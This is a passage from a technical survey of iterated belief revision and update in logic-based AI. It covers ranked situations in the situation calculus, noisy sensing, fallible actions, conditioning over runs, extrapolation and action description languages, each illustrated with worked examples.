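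Fixed ranks may seem too rigid for an example James Delgrande suggested, in which a cat at home is most probably asleep, but most probably awake after its owner phones. Shapiro and colleagues handle the case by adding a fluent for whether the phone's ringer is loud enough to wake the cat.

| Rank | Ringer | Cat before the call | Cat after the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | loud | asleep | awake |
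| 1 | loud | awake | awake |
| 2 | quiet | asleep | asleep |
| 3 | quiet | awake | awake |

The owner's belief changes because the cat's state changes within the situation of rank 0. If the owner first learns that the ringer is quiet, that rules out the first two rows, and the owner expects the cat to sleep through the call. The modeller has to give the owner an opinion about the ringer. Shapiro and colleagues defend this by asking why anyone would expect a call to wake the cat without thinking the ringer was loud enough.

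### Which postulates hold

To compare their account with the standard postulates, Shapiro and colleagues define a revision by φ as an action that senses whether φ is true and changes nothing else, performed when φ is true. They define an update by φ as an action that always makes φ true and senses nothing.

| Postulates | Proved | Main exception | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGM | AGM1–4, AGM6 | AGM5 | The agent may have no accessible situation in which φ is true. |
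| update | U1, U3, U4 | U2 | An action that makes φ true may have other effects. |
| Darwiche-Pearl | C1, C3, C4 | C2 | Accurate sensors never contradict one another about an unchanged world. |

If the modeller had left out the situations of rank 2, the agent in the example would have had no situations left when it learned it was in room 2. It would then have believed everything, and no later action could have helped, because sensing only removes situations. U2 fails because, for example, painting a red wall red leaves it red but makes it wet. The revisions C2 describes are undefined, so C2 does not exactly fail.

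Shapiro and the same co-authors published a longer version under the same title, *Iterated belief change in the situation calculus* (2011). According to Schwering and Lakemeyer, in *A Semantic Account of Iterated Belief Revision in the Situation Calculus* (2014), the 2011 version satisfies every AGM postulate except AGM5 if the actual situation is always accessible. Under that assumption, sensing can never leave the agent with contradictory beliefs. AGM5 fails only because it also covers revision by a contradiction, which no accurate sensor can report.

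### A form of belief evolution

Hunter and Delgrande proved that, under certain restrictions, the account of Shapiro and colleagues is an instance of belief evolution. They consider theories in which all the fluents are yes-or-no properties of a situation, the axioms settle every question, and there is exactly one accessible initial situation for each state. The ranks of the initial situations then order all the states, and this ordering defines an AGM operator. If the agent performs an action A and then senses a fluent, with α as the resulting observation, its beliefs are

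(κ * α⁻¹(A)) ⋄ A,

as in belief evolution. The proof depends on the fixed ranks. A situation survives the sensing if A leads from its initial state into α, which means that the initial state is in the pre-image of α. Since ranks never change, the best survivors are the results of performing A in the most plausible states in the pre-image.

(The theorem, as printed, takes the value of the sensed fluent from S₀, before the action. The proof uses its value afterwards, which is the right one. If a lamp is off and the agent toggles it, the sensor returns "on", and the agent has to trace back that result and not "off".)

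The theorem covers one action and one reading, but the same reasoning works for any sequence of them. Accurate readings never conflict, because the actual initial state is in all their pre-images, so the agent never has to discard an observation. The account therefore also gives the right answer in the extended litmus problem. If the agent dips the paper and senses that it is still white, only the situations with plain paper remain. The account also handles actions that lead from different states to the same state, which caused trouble for Hunter and Delgrande's shifted ordering. The resulting situations stay separate, each with its own rank, and the agent believes it is in the better-ranked one.

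Hunter and Delgrande argue that the failures of the AGM postulates are not a defect, because sensing in the situation calculus is really belief evolution, and we should not expect those postulates to hold when actions and observations interact. This doesn't fully explain AGM5, which can fail even when the agent has only sensed, because the modeller has left out initial situations that the agent needs. The theorem assumes an initial situation for every state, and in such a theory an accurate reading always leaves at least one situation. Shapiro and colleagues had already noted that a modeller can satisfy AGM5 by including enough initial situations.

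### Sensors that make mistakes

Belief evolution can handle conflicting observations, but the account with fixed ranks cannot. Ma, Liu and Miller (2012), in *Belief change with noisy sensing in the situation calculus*, show how one false reading can make the fixed-rank account fail. In their example, an agent considers only two situations possible. In the true one, it is in room 1 and both lights are off. In the other, which it finds more plausible, it is in room 2 and both lights are on. Its light sensor wrongly returns "on", which removes the true situation. Then its location sensor correctly returns "room 1", which removes the other, leaving none.

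Ma and colleagues keep all the situations and change their ranks instead. Let m be the highest rank of any initial situation. After each reading, the rank of every situation that conflicts with it rises by m + 1, and the ranks of those consistent with it all fall by the same amount, so that the lowest becomes 0. In the example m is 1, so the increase is 2.

| Event | In room 2, both lights on | In room 1, both lights off (true) |
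|---|---|---|
| at first | 0 | 1 |
| light sensor wrongly returns "on" | 0 | 3 |
| location sensor returns "room 1" | 2 | 0 |

The agent ends up with the right belief. Ma and colleagues also prove that if some sequence of actions would identify the actual situation when every reading is accurate, an agent that keeps repeating the sequence will, in the long run, be right at least as often as all the readings in one pass are accurate. With three independent readings that are each accurate 90% of the time, that is at least 0.9³, or about 73% of the time.

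More readings do not improve this figure, because the best situation that fits the latest reading always drops to rank 0, however high its rank was. As in belief evolution with recency, one late reading overrides any number of earlier ones. Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque's *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* (1999) represents the agent's beliefs with probabilities instead of ranks.

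### Actions that go wrong

In these accounts, the agent is never wrong about which actions it has performed. But *Belief Revision with Sensing and Fallible Actions* (Delgrande and Levesque, 2012) lets the agent intend one action and perform another. Suppose three switches are off, and the agent means to flip the middle one but flips the left one in bad light. It then wrongly believes that the left switch is still off. Its beliefs depend on both the action it thinks it performed and the one it did perform, so Delgrande and Levesque keep track of both. For each action, the modeller lists the others that may occur in its place. The list can depend on the situation. For example, an agent may press a neighbouring button in the dark but never with the light on.

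In the worked example, an object is not red, but the agent doesn't know whether it is. The agent tries to paint the object red, but nothing happens. The agent then senses that the object is not red.

| What happened | Rank after the attempt | Rank after sensing |
|---|---|---|
| not red at first, painted | 0 | 2 |
| red at first, painted | 0 | 2 |
| not red at first, nothing happened | 1 | 0 |
| red at first, nothing happened | 1 | 3 |

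After the attempt, the agent believes that the object is red. After sensing, it believes that the painting failed and that the object was never red.

Sensing here is lexicographic revision. Delgrande and Levesque add a second way of learning, in which somebody informs the agent that φ is true. Informing satisfies all the AGM and Darwiche-Pearl postulates, since an informant, unlike an accurate sensor, can say φ and then ¬φ. By default the agent believes the latest information, so hearsay can override what it has just sensed. Delgrande and Levesque suggest avoiding this by using pairs of ranks, where sensing changes the first rank and informing changes the second.

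A situation in which the agent performed the wrong action gets a higher rank than every situation that existed before the action. Suppose the agent is almost certain that a lamp is on, means to toggle it, and then sees that it is on. Either the lamp was off at first or the agent missed the switch. As under belief evolution, the agent always chooses the first explanation, however implausible it was. In the painting example, the agent concluded that the action had failed only because no initial situation could explain an unpainted object. Delgrande and Levesque accept that a finer scale would often be better, and point out that a modeller can give different mistakes different ranks.

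Delgrande and Levesque also answer the objection about introspection. Suppose someone's laptop is very reliable and the weather is not. The person believes that the laptop works and the weather is fine, and gives rank 5 to a broken laptop in fine weather and rank 6 to a broken laptop in bad weather. If all accessible situations must share one ranking, then even in the situation where the laptop is broken, the person must give bad weather rank 6, when rank 1 would make more sense. An agent can be right about its own beliefs as long as its most plausible situations agree about which situations are most plausible. This seems correct, but the axiom they print for initial situations still requires the whole ranking to be the same, which rules out their own example.

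### Where the ranks come from

To avoid ranking every initial situation by hand, Shapiro and colleagues use conditionals, where φ ⇒ ψ means that ψ is true in the most plausible situations in which φ is true. They describe the agent in the two rooms with two conditionals. It believes that it is in room 1 and the light there is off, and if that light turned out to be on, it would still believe that it was in room 1. But many rankings satisfy both conditionals, and in some the agent concludes that it is in room 2 when it senses that the light in its room is on. So Shapiro and colleagues add two negated conditionals, which together mean that if the agent learned it was in room 2 with the light on, it would have no opinion about the light in room 1.

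Schwering and Lakemeyer avoid negated conditionals by stating that the conditionals are *all* the agent believes, which they call *only-believing*. They replace the negated conditionals with another ordinary conditional, which says that if the agent is in room 2, the light there is off. The conditionals then determine the ranking. Rank 0 contains every situation that violates none of them. The modeller then drops each conditional whose "if" part is true in some situation at that rank. Rank 1 contains the remaining situations that violate none of the conditionals that are left, and so on.

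| Rank | Agent's location | Lights | Situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | room 1 | room 1 off | 2 |
| 1 | room 1 | room 1 on | 2 |
| 1 | room 2 | both off | 1 |
| 2 | room 2 | at least one on | 3 |

Schwering and Lakemeyer prove that this always produces exactly one ranking, and in the example the agent comes to the same beliefs as before.

Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque (2018), in *Specifying Plausibility Levels for Iterated Belief Change in the Situation Calculus*, found that only-believing can give too few plausibility ranks. If all the agent believes is that a lamp is on and a door is closed, there are only two ranks, one for the situations where both claims are true and one for everything else. An agent that learns the lamp is off therefore also loses its belief about the door. The number of ranks is also never more than one above the number of conditionals, which is too few for an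 agent who thinks that a conspiracy of n people is always more plausible than one of n + 1.

Klassen and colleagues therefore count *abnormalities*. The agent knows that the lamp is on unless there is one abnormality, and that the door is closed unless there is another. It prefers the situations with the fewest abnormalities, so if it learns that the lamp is off, it still believes that the door is closed. In this simple case, the number of abnormalities in a situation is its Hamming distance from what the agent initially believed.

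Abnormalities can also have different priorities, so that a single serious one outweighs any number of minor ones. Suppose an agent believes that a light is on because its switch is up and its bulb works, and thinks a burnt-out bulb much less plausible than a switch that is down. In fact the switch is up and the bulb has burnt out. The agent sees that the light is off and concludes that the switch is down. It flips the switch, sees that the light is still off, and concludes that the bulb has burnt out. It now has no reason to think that the switch was down to begin with, so it takes back its first conclusion.

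### Events the agent did not see

Two accurate readings can disagree because something happened between them. *Iterated Belief Change and Exogeneous Actions in the Situation Calculus* (Shapiro and Pagnucco, 2004) allows for this. As Klassen and colleagues describe the account, the accessible situations contain the agent's own actions in the right order, with the same sensing results, but any number of exogenous actions may have occurred between them. The agent prefers situations of lower rank and, among those of equal rank, the ones with the fewest exogenous actions.

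Because this rule compares ranks first, it favours hidden events over mistaken beliefs as explanations. Boutilier's agent is sure that it is dipping litmus paper into an acid, but then sees that the paper is blue. If somebody could have switched the contents of the beaker, the agent always concludes that somebody did, and never that it was wrong about the liquid. This is because the situations that began with an acid have the lowest rank, and adding exogenous actions to them never raises it.

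Klassen and colleagues address this problem by letting actions create and remove abnormalities. The modeller can assign one abnormality to a beaker that held a base from the start and another to a switch of its contents, then decide which is more serious. In their own example, both rain and a flood make the ground wet, but a flood is the more serious abnormality, so an agent that sees wet ground concludes that it has rained, even if there was a flood. An event can also be more plausible than its absence. If money lying in the street is abnormal and theft removes the abnormality, an agent that knows there was money in the street believes, without looking, that somebody has taken it.

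Fang and Liu's *Multiagent Knowledge and Belief Change in the Situation Calculus* (2013) handles several agents and ranks actions as well as situations. Klassen's thesis, *Representing Plausible Beliefs about States …* (2021), extends the use of abnormalities from single events to ongoing background processes described by a program.

### Learning what actions do

In all these accounts, the agent's beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct. In the later paper *Changing Beliefs about Domain Dynamics in the Situation Calculus*, Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque drop this assumption by putting abnormalities into the successor state axioms. In their example, an agent believes that it will be holding any object it tries to pick up. It tries twice to pick up a cup and once to pick up a dish, and after each attempt it senses that it is holding nothing.

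The modeller allows three kinds of exception. A single attempt may fail for no lasting reason (weight 2), the agent may be unable to pick up a particular object (weight 3), or it may be unable to pick up anything slippery (weight 4). The agent adds up the weights of the exceptions each explanation needs.

| Explanation | After one failure with the cup | After two failures with the cup | After a failure with the dish too |
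|---|---|---|---|
| Each failure was a one-off. | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| The agent cannot pick up the cup, and any other failure was a one-off. | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| The agent cannot pick up slippery things. | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The agent first treats the failure as an accident, then blames the cup, and finally decides that it cannot pick up slippery things and that the cup and the dish are both slippery. This final theory is also wrong, because in the example the agent cannot pick up anything. The agent will never reach that conclusion, since the modeller has not included an exception that covers all objects. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that the modeller has to anticipate how an action may turn out to behave.

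They point out that abnormalities can also represent unreliable sensors. The agent senses whether φ is true or there is an abnormality, rather than whether φ alone is true, so false positives are possible. If the modeller also adds an equally weighted abnormality for false negatives, each wrong reading counts separately. An agent with no prior opinion about a lamp will then believe the majority of its readings and not just the latest one, even though no action or reading ever changes the rank of a situation.

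## Beliefs about whole histories

Shapiro and colleagues have an agent rank the situations it might have started in, but not the events that might have happened since. Friedman and Halpern let the agent rank whole courses of events. They wanted a kind of belief change that allows for a changing world and can still correct beliefs about the past.

### Runs and plausibility

A *run* describes one complete way that events could unfold. For every moment, it gives the state of the world and everything the agent has observed so far. Before observing anything, the agent finds some runs more plausible than others, and this assessment is its *prior*. As it makes observations, it discards the runs that do not fit them and believes whatever is true in all the most plausible runs left. Friedman and Halpern call this *conditioning*, as in probability theory.

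Katsuno and Mendelzon's room example shows how much conditioning can do. Either the book or the magazine is on the floor, and somebody may have sent in a robot to put the book there. The agent thinks it unlikely that a robot was sent, so the runs with a robot have rank 1.

| On the floor at first | Robot sent in? | On the floor now | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| book | no | book | 0 |
| magazine | no | magazine | 0 |
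| book | yes | book | 1 |
| magazine | yes | book and magazine | 1 |

If the agent learns that the robot went in, only the last two runs remain. They tie, so the agent has no opinion about the magazine, as it would by update. If it learns only that the book is on the floor, it discards the second run. The first is the best of the other three, so the agent concludes that the magazine is not on the floor, as it would by revision. Both cases apply the same operation to the same prior, but with different information.

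Ranking functions, probabilities and plausibility orderings are all *plausibility measures*. A plausibility measure is a function Pl that assigns a value to every set of runs, where a set must be at least as plausible as any of its subsets. The values need not be numbers, and some may be incomparable. An agent believes a claim if the set of runs where the claim is true is more plausible than the set where it is false.

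Friedman and Halpern add a condition for any three sets A, B and C that have no runs in common:

If Pl(A ∪ B) > Pl(C) and Pl(A ∪ C) > Pl(B), then Pl(A) > Pl(B ∪ C).

This condition guarantees that an agent that believes two claims also believes their conjunction. To see why, let A contain the runs where both claims are true, B those where only the first is true, and C those where the first is false. Ranks meet the condition, but ordinary probabilities can violate it, for example when each set has probability 1/3.

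Conditioning doesn't change the relative plausibility of the remaining runs. If A and B are sets of runs that fit everything the agent has observed, A is now at least as plausible as B if and only if it was in the prior. Shapiro and colleagues' fixed ranks work the same way, since sensing removes situations without reordering the others. Friedman and Halpern assume that the agent always knows what time it is and never forgets an observation.

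### Two kinds of prior

Revision and update are both conditioning, under different restrictions.

| | AGM revision | Katsuno-Mendelzon update |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the world | No fluent ever changes. | Any state may follow any other. |
| Prior | Any two sets of runs are comparable, and a union is as plausible as its more plausible part. | Of two runs with the same beginning, the one with the smaller change where they first differ is more plausible. |
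| What the agent rules out | No initial state | No sequence of states |
| Observations | They carry no information beyond being true. | They carry no information beyond being true. |

Under the restrictions for revision, the prior amounts to a plausibility ordering of states. Friedman and Halpern illustrate conditioning with an agent that is testing a circuit and considers runs with fewer broken components more plausible. If its readings fit a fault in component 1, a fault in component 3, or a double fault in components 2 and 7, it believes that either 1 or 3 is broken, but not both. If the next reading fits neither single fault, it drops both explanations and considers larger sets of faults. No component breaks or recovers during the tests, so a surprising reading always means the agent's earlier belief was wrong.

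Observations in these systems are always accurate, so an agent can never learn that a lamp is on and later that it is off unless a fluent changes. The match with AGM revision therefore holds only for observations that are compatible with one another. The match with update holds for any sequence of observations that are each consistent, since the world may change between them.

Friedman and Halpern consider the restriction on observations strong. Suppose a woman's children often leave the basement light on, and she rarely goes down there. If the light is on, it is more plausible that she is outdoors than in the basement. But if she sees that it is on, she must be in the basement, so seeing the light tells her more than that it is on.

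The prior for update compares two runs only if they start in the same state. (The printed formula has the inequality reversed, but the text makes clear that smaller changes are more plausible.) The agent therefore keeps the best runs from each starting state, as postulate U8 requires. Since the first difference between two runs settles the comparison, the agent never accepts a larger change early to avoid an inexplicable one later. For each observation, it moves from every state it believes possible to the nearest states that fit, using only its current belief state.

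### The missing fuel

Friedman and Halpern use an example, which they credit to Boutilier, to show what can go wrong. At time 1, a woman parks her car outside her house with a full tank. At time 2 she is indoors. At time 3 she comes out and sees the car where she left it, and at time 4 she notices that the tank is no longer full. The table shows some of the runs that fit her observations, using the fluents Parked and Full.

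| What happened | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 | Time 4 | First change | Changes in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fuel disappeared after she came out. | {Parked, Full} | {Parked, Full} | {Parked, Full} | {Parked} | 3 to 4 | 1 |
| It disappeared just before she came out. | {Parked, Full} | {Parked, Full} | {Parked} | {Parked} | 2 to 3 | 1 |
| It disappeared as soon as she went in. | {Parked, Full} | {Parked} | {Parked} | {Parked} | 1 to 2 | 1 |
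| Her spouse borrowed the car. | {Parked, Full} | ∅ | {Parked} | {Parked} | 1 to 2 | 3 |

Update selects the first row because its first change comes later than that of any other row. The woman concludes that the fuel has just vanished for no apparent reason. A better explanation is that the car leaked while she was indoors, if it has leaked before, or that her spouse drove it, if her spouse has a key.

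Further evidence doesn't help. Suppose she wrote down the mileage when she parked, and at time 5 she sees that it has gone up. Update starts from the state she now believes to be the case, so she has to conclude that the odometer has just moved while the car stood still. She cannot revise her belief about time 2 to conclude that the car was on the road then.

Friedman and Halpern also prove a result in favour of update. They say that an observation gives *sufficient information* about a change from s to s′ if no state that fits the observation is closer to s than s′ is. If an agent's beliefs are correct and it gets sufficient information about the next change, its beliefs will stay correct. The car owner does not get sufficient information if her spouse borrows the car. She observes nothing at time 2, which fits the state in which the car has not moved, and that state is closer to the old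 one than the state in which the car is gone. Friedman and Halpern think that agents may often have sufficient information in database applications, but less often when they reason about actions.

They concede that the example depends partly on how they represent update. Katsuno and Mendelzon's theory doesn't cover sequences of changes, so another prior might satisfy the same postulates without postponing every abnormal event. They argue that their representation is the most straightforward way to capture the theory.

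The problem with U8 and U3 also returns when some changes are impossible. An agent that thinks Mr. Bond may be dead and then sees him alive should drop the states in which he was dead, but the two postulates together forbid this.

### Completing a sequence of observations

Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues use *extrapolation* to mean working out what changed between an agent's observations when nobody carried out an action. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and Lang (2011) developed a family of operators for this task in *Belief extrapolation (or how to reason about observations and unpredicted change)*.

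An extrapolation operator starts from a *scenario*, which gives one observation, possibly empty, for each time. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states, one for each time. The operator takes all the trajectories that fit the scenario, selects the best ones under some ordering, and returns the states they pass through at each time. The usual orderings express *inertia*, the assumption that things stay as they are unless something changes them. A simple one ranks trajectories by how many times fluents change, with fewer changes being better.

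*Formalization of belief change and stories in AI* (Dupin de Saint-Cyr, 2026) describes a box that holds either an apple or a banana, but not both. Suppose the agent knows this at time 0, observes nothing at time 1, and hears a report at time 2.

| Report at time 2 | Trajectories with the fewest changes | Changes | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no apple in the box. | {Banana}, {Banana}, {Banana} | 0 | The box held a banana all along. |
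| The box is empty. | {Apple}, {Apple}, ∅<br>{Apple}, ∅, ∅<br>{Banana}, {Banana}, ∅<br>{Banana}, ∅, ∅ | 1 | Somebody took the fruit, but the agent does not know which fruit or when. |

The agent learns about the past from one report and infers a change from the other, without having to decide beforehand whether to revise or update. In Dupin de Saint-Cyr's version, the agent hears either that there is no apple, which calls for revision, or that an apple thief has been there, which calls for update. Extrapolation cannot directly use the report of the thief, because trajectories contain states, not events.

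Counting changes also gives a better answer for the car. The first three rows of the table tie, so the owner knows that the fuel disappeared but not when. She still rules out the drive, which takes three changes (two in Parked and one in Full), unless the modeller uses an ordering that treats the drive as a single event.

Dupin de Saint-Cyr and Lang (2024), in *Reasoning about unpredicted change and explicit time*, call an unpredicted change in a fluent a *surprise* and explain dated observations by sets of surprises. The task resembles finding the faults in a circuit, so they can reuse methods from automated diagnosis. With suitable probabilities for the changes, they can also calculate the probability of each explanation.

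Extrapolation by the fewest changes is a kind of revision. It ranks trajectories in which nothing ever changes highest. In effect, the agent starts out believing that nothing will change and revises that belief with the dated observations, using an AGM operator on trajectories instead of states.

### An ordering that step-by-step scores cannot express

A graded world view also orders trajectories, by adding up ranks for the states and actions at each step. Hunter and Delgrande note that an extrapolation operator can reproduce any such ordering, and they prove that some extrapolation operators use orderings that no graded world view can produce. Their proof uses two fluents, here called Lamp (the lamp is on) and Door (the door is open). The agent observes Lamp at time 0, both Lamp and Door at time 1, and Door at time 2. Four trajectories fit these observations.

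| Trajectory | Time 0 | Time 1 | Time 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | {Lamp, Door} | {Lamp, Door} | {Door} | x + y |
| T2 | {Lamp, Door} | {Lamp, Door} | {Lamp, Door} | x + y′ |
| T3 | {Lamp} | {Lamp, Door} | {Door} | x′ + y |
| T4 | {Lamp} | {Lamp, Door} | {Lamp, Door} | x′ + y′ |

All four trajectories pass through the same state at time 1, so each one's score is the score of the part before time 1, x or x′, plus the score of the part after, y or y′. Suppose T1, T2 and T3 are the best trajectories and T4 is worse. If a graded world view could express this ordering, T1, T2 and T3 would have the same score. Equal scores for T1 and T2 give y = y′, and equal scores for T1 and T3 give x = x′. But then T4 would have the same score too, which contradicts the ordering.

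The ordering makes sense for an agent who thinks that anyone who opened the door would have turned off the lamp on leaving, but who has no opinion about the lamp if the door was already open. Bob's belief that either both women had bitten his cookie or neither had raises the same difficulty. Ranking the results of actions does not help, because those ranks also apply to only one step at a time.

The result is not an objection to the simplest extrapolation operator. Counting changes would select only T2, and a graded world view can make the same selection if, for every set of fluents, there is an action that reverses exactly those fluents and whose rank is the number of fluents it reverses.

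Extrapolation has disadvantages too. Hunter and Delgrande point out that it does not represent actions explicitly. An ordering of trajectories with n states also does not determine an ordering of those with n + 1, so the modeller has to supply a new one when the agent acts again. In a graded world view, each new step just adds its own ranks.

Liberatore and Schaerf (2000), in *BReLS*, addressed the related problem of integrating several knowledge bases. Liberatore, in *Research*, describes their program as a belief revision system that linearly combines the reliability of its sources. In this respect it is closer to a graded world view than to extrapolation, because reliabilities add up and several weak sources can outweigh a strong one.

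### The cost of a prior

With a suitable prior, conditioning gives the car owner a sensible answer. Suppose her spouse's driving off has rank 2, bringing the car back with less fuel has rank 0, and a sudden loss of fuel from a parked car has rank 5. Until time 4, the lowest-ranked run is the one in which nothing has happened. When she sees that fuel is missing, the drive has rank 2 and the other explanations have rank 5. She now infers that her spouse drove the car, so she believes it was away at time 2, although at that time she believed it was outside.

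Conditioning also works in cases that the standard postulates do not cover, such as irreversible changes, faults that nobody can observe directly, and observations whose meaning depends on what the agent has just done. For example, a loud noise is surprising unless the agent has just fired a gun.

Specifying the prior is difficult. Friedman and Halpern point out that there are uncountably many runs even if the world has only two states. With ten actions, the litmus problem, which has eight states, still allows 8¹¹ sequences of states, or about 8.6 billion. Friedman and Halpern suggest a Markov assumption, under which the plausibility of a step depends only on the state where it begins. A modeller using ranks then needs 8 numbers for the starting states and 64 for the steps. Boutilier's generalized update uses numbers of this kind.

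The assumption has the same limitation as a graded world view. If the ranks of the steps are summed, no prior of this kind can put T1, T2 and T3 above T4 unless the modeller adds a fluent that records whether somebody opened the door. The modeller must therefore choose between a prior that is too large to write down, one that cannot link distant events, and one with extra fluents for every link that matters.

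### Whether revision and update remain distinct

Friedman and Halpern argue that much of the difference between revision and update comes from the language. Like Lang, they attach a time to each fluent, so that its truth value never changes. A system for update then meets nearly all the requirements for revision. The two exceptions are that some runs are still incomparable and that an agent at time 1 cannot observe what will be true at time 2. Friedman and Halpern consider neither serious.

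In *AGM Revision of Beliefs about Action and Time*, van Zee, Doder and colleagues developed a logic for revising dated beliefs about facts and actions. They proved versions of Katsuno and Mendelzon's theorem and Darwiche and Pearl's theorem for it. Earlier, in *Conditional Logics of Belief Change*, Friedman and Halpern used axioms to characterise revision and update as two members of a larger class of operations.

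Adding times to the fluents doesn't make update any more sensible, though. The prior is unchanged, so the car owner still believes that her fuel vanished at the last moment. To reach a more sensible conclusion, she has to change her view of which events are plausible.

Other researchers still separate revision from update. Dupin de Saint-Cyr presents revision as a tool for changes in beliefs, update for changes in the world, and extrapolation for stories. *On Stochastic Belief Revision and Update and their Combination* (2016) uses probabilities for both, but distinguishes information that comes from the world's evolution from information that somebody reveals about the world. Hunter and Delgrande also treat actions and observations as different kinds of event, although they rank both in the same way.

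The robot example supports a distinction between kinds of information, but not between kinds of reasoning. The two answers differ only because learning that a robot went in excludes different runs than learning that the book is on the floor. Hunter and Delgrande observe that in practice it is often unclear whether conflicting information results from an unseen action or from a mistaken belief. An agent with separate operations for revision and update has to decide which it is before choosing an operation. An agent with a prior over histories can instead condition on what it has learned, and the most plausible remaining runs will contain either the action or the mistake.

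## Describing action domains and computing the beliefs

A prior over billions of histories is too large to write out, and a transition system also soon becomes too large to list, since every action needs an arrow from every state. Researchers therefore use *action languages*, which describe all the arrows in a few statements.

### From statements to arrows

Gelfond and Lifschitz's language A, from 1993, has one kind of statement:

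A causes f if g₁ ∧ … ∧ gₚ

Here A is an action, and f and each g are *literals*, meaning fluents or negated fluents. Two statements describe the whole litmus domain:

dip causes Red if Acid ∧ ¬Blue

dip causes Blue if ¬Acid ∧ ¬Red

To find the arrow for an action A from a state s, one collects the effects f of all the statements about A whose conditions are true in s. Call this set E(A, s). If we write each state as the set of literals true in it, the new state s′ must satisfy

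E(A, s) ⊆ s′ ⊆ E(A, s) ∪ s.

The left half guarantees that every effect occurs, and the right half guarantees that nothing else changes, because every literal in s′ is either an effect or was already true. For example, with white paper and an acid, s is {¬Red, ¬Blue, Acid} and the only effect is Red, so s′ must be {Red, ¬Blue, Acid}. As with Reiter's axioms in the situation calculus, the modeller does not have to list what an action leaves unchanged.

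The two statements generate all eight rows of the litmus table, including the unrealistic row in which blue paper stays blue in an acid. The modeller can correct that row by deleting "∧ ¬Blue" from the first statement and adding "dip causes ¬Blue if Acid". To model the extended problem, in which the paper may be plain, the modeller adds Litmus to both original conditions.

### Sensing that cannot correct a mistake

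Two groups extended A with sensing actions in 2001. Lobo, Mendez and Taylor's language A_K has statements of the form "O causes to know f if g", and Son and Baral's version has "O determines f". In both, after sensing, the agent keeps only the states it believed possible that agree with the reading. The condition g in A_K allows one more outcome, in which the agent learns that g is false. For example, if looking at the paper shows its colour only when the light is on, an agent that looks and cannot see the colour learns that the light is off.

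This works as long as the agent's belief state contains the actual state. Boutilier's agent, which wrongly expects an acid, believes { {Red, Acid} } after the dip. Under the statement "look causes to know Blue", the agent keeps the believed states in which Blue is true if the paper is blue, and those in which Blue is false if it is not. The paper is blue, but Blue is false in the agent's only believed state, so its belief state becomes empty and no later action can restore it.

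*A Logic Programming Approach to Regression Based Repair* (Tardivo, Pham and colleagues, 2021) uses a related language in which the sensing rule deletes empty outcomes. That leaves only the outcome in which the paper is not blue, so the agent still believes { {Red, Acid} } while looking at blue paper.

Hunter and Delgrande argue that both extensions of A fail to satisfy their five interaction properties because the extensions compute the effects of actions and of sensing one after the other. They are right about the rule that deletes empty outcomes, which violates P1, the requirement that the agent accept any observation its actions make possible. The empty belief state is also a failure, but the properties, read literally, do not exclude it here.

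Adding an AGM operator to revise the agent's current beliefs would avoid the empty set, but the agent could then believe it is in a state that its actions cannot produce, as when it believed that the litmus paper it had just dipped was white.

### A language for mistaken beliefs

Hunter and Delgrande, in *An Action Description Language for Iterated Belief Change*, published in 2007, instead build belief evolution into the language. Their language, A_B, keeps the statements of A and adds statements of the form

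O causes to believe φ if g₁ ∧ … ∧ gₚ

where φ can be any formula. The semantics uses pairs ⟨s, κ⟩, in which s is the actual state and κ is the belief state. The actual state need not be in κ. If the agent performs the actions A₁, …, Aₙ and then the sensing action O, the calculation has three steps:

1. Move s along the arrows for A₁ to Aₙ to get the new actual state s′.
2. Join with "and" every φ that O causes the agent to believe under conditions that are true in s′. The result is the observation.
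3. Apply belief evolution to κ, the actions and this observation.

An action description is *reliable* if the condition of every sensing statement entails φ, the formula that the statement causes the agent to believe. The statement "look causes to believe Blue if Blue" is reliable, whereas "look causes to believe Blue" makes the agent believe that the paper is blue whatever its colour. Hunter and Delgrande prove that, under a reliable description, a belief state that contains the actual state will continue to contain it as actions occur. They also translate both earlier languages into theirs. For example, "look determines Blue" becomes the reliable statement above together with "look causes to believe ¬Blue if ¬Blue".

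Their example concerns a zoo keeper who feeds a crocodile from a bag that holds either chickens or ducks. Chicken cures the crocodile if it is sick, and two ducks in a row make it sick:

- Feed causes FullChicken if Chicken
- Feed causes ¬Sick if Chicken
- Feed causes FullDuck if ¬Chicken
- Feed causes Sick if FullDuck ∧ ¬Chicken
- Look causes to believe Sick if Sick

The keeper believes the bag holds chickens and the crocodile is healthy and has not eaten, so κ = { {Chicken} }. In fact the bag holds ducks and somebody has already fed the crocodile once, so the actual state is {FullDuck}. The keeper feeds the crocodile, expecting {Chicken, FullChicken}, and sees that it is sick. In A_K the keeper would now have an empty belief state.

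Belief evolution needs the pre-image of "sick" under Feed. A literal f is true after an action A if A makes it true, or if it was true before and A does not make it false. Writing PRE(A, f) for the condition under which A causes f, the pre-image is therefore

PRE(A, f) ∨ (f ∧ ¬PRE(A, ¬f)).

(The printed version lacks the ¬ in front of the second PRE.) For the crocodile this gives the states in which the bag holds ducks and the crocodile either has already eaten a duck or is already sick. Hunter and Delgrande list only those in which it has eaten a duck. With Hamming distance, the omission affects the keeper's beliefs about the past. {FullDuck} and {Sick} both differ from {Chicken} in two fluents, so the keeper can't tell whether the crocodile had already eaten a duck or was already sick. Both states lead to {FullDuck, Sick}, so the keeper is certain that the bag holds ducks and the crocodile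 is now sick.

### Explaining a mistake by hidden actions

Hunter and Delgrande also propose *topological revision*, a revision operator that needs no separate measure of distance. It selects the states in the observation that the agent can reach from its belief state by the fewest actions. In effect, the agent explains its mistake by the shortest sequence of actions that it could have missed before it started.

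To apply this to the crocodile, they add an action, Exchange, that swaps chickens for ducks or vice versa. The search from {Chicken} goes as follows.

| Hidden actions | States reached | In the pre-image? |
|---|---|---|
| none | {Chicken} | no |
| one | {Chicken, FullChicken} by Feed; ∅ by Exchange | no |
| two | {FullDuck} by Exchange, then Feed | yes |

The other sequences of two actions lead to states outside the pre-image. The keeper concludes that somebody exchanged the food and fed the crocodile a duck, so the two explanations are no longer tied. If the keeper also kept count of the ducks, topological revision would reduce the count by two, one for the hidden feeding and one for the keeper's own.

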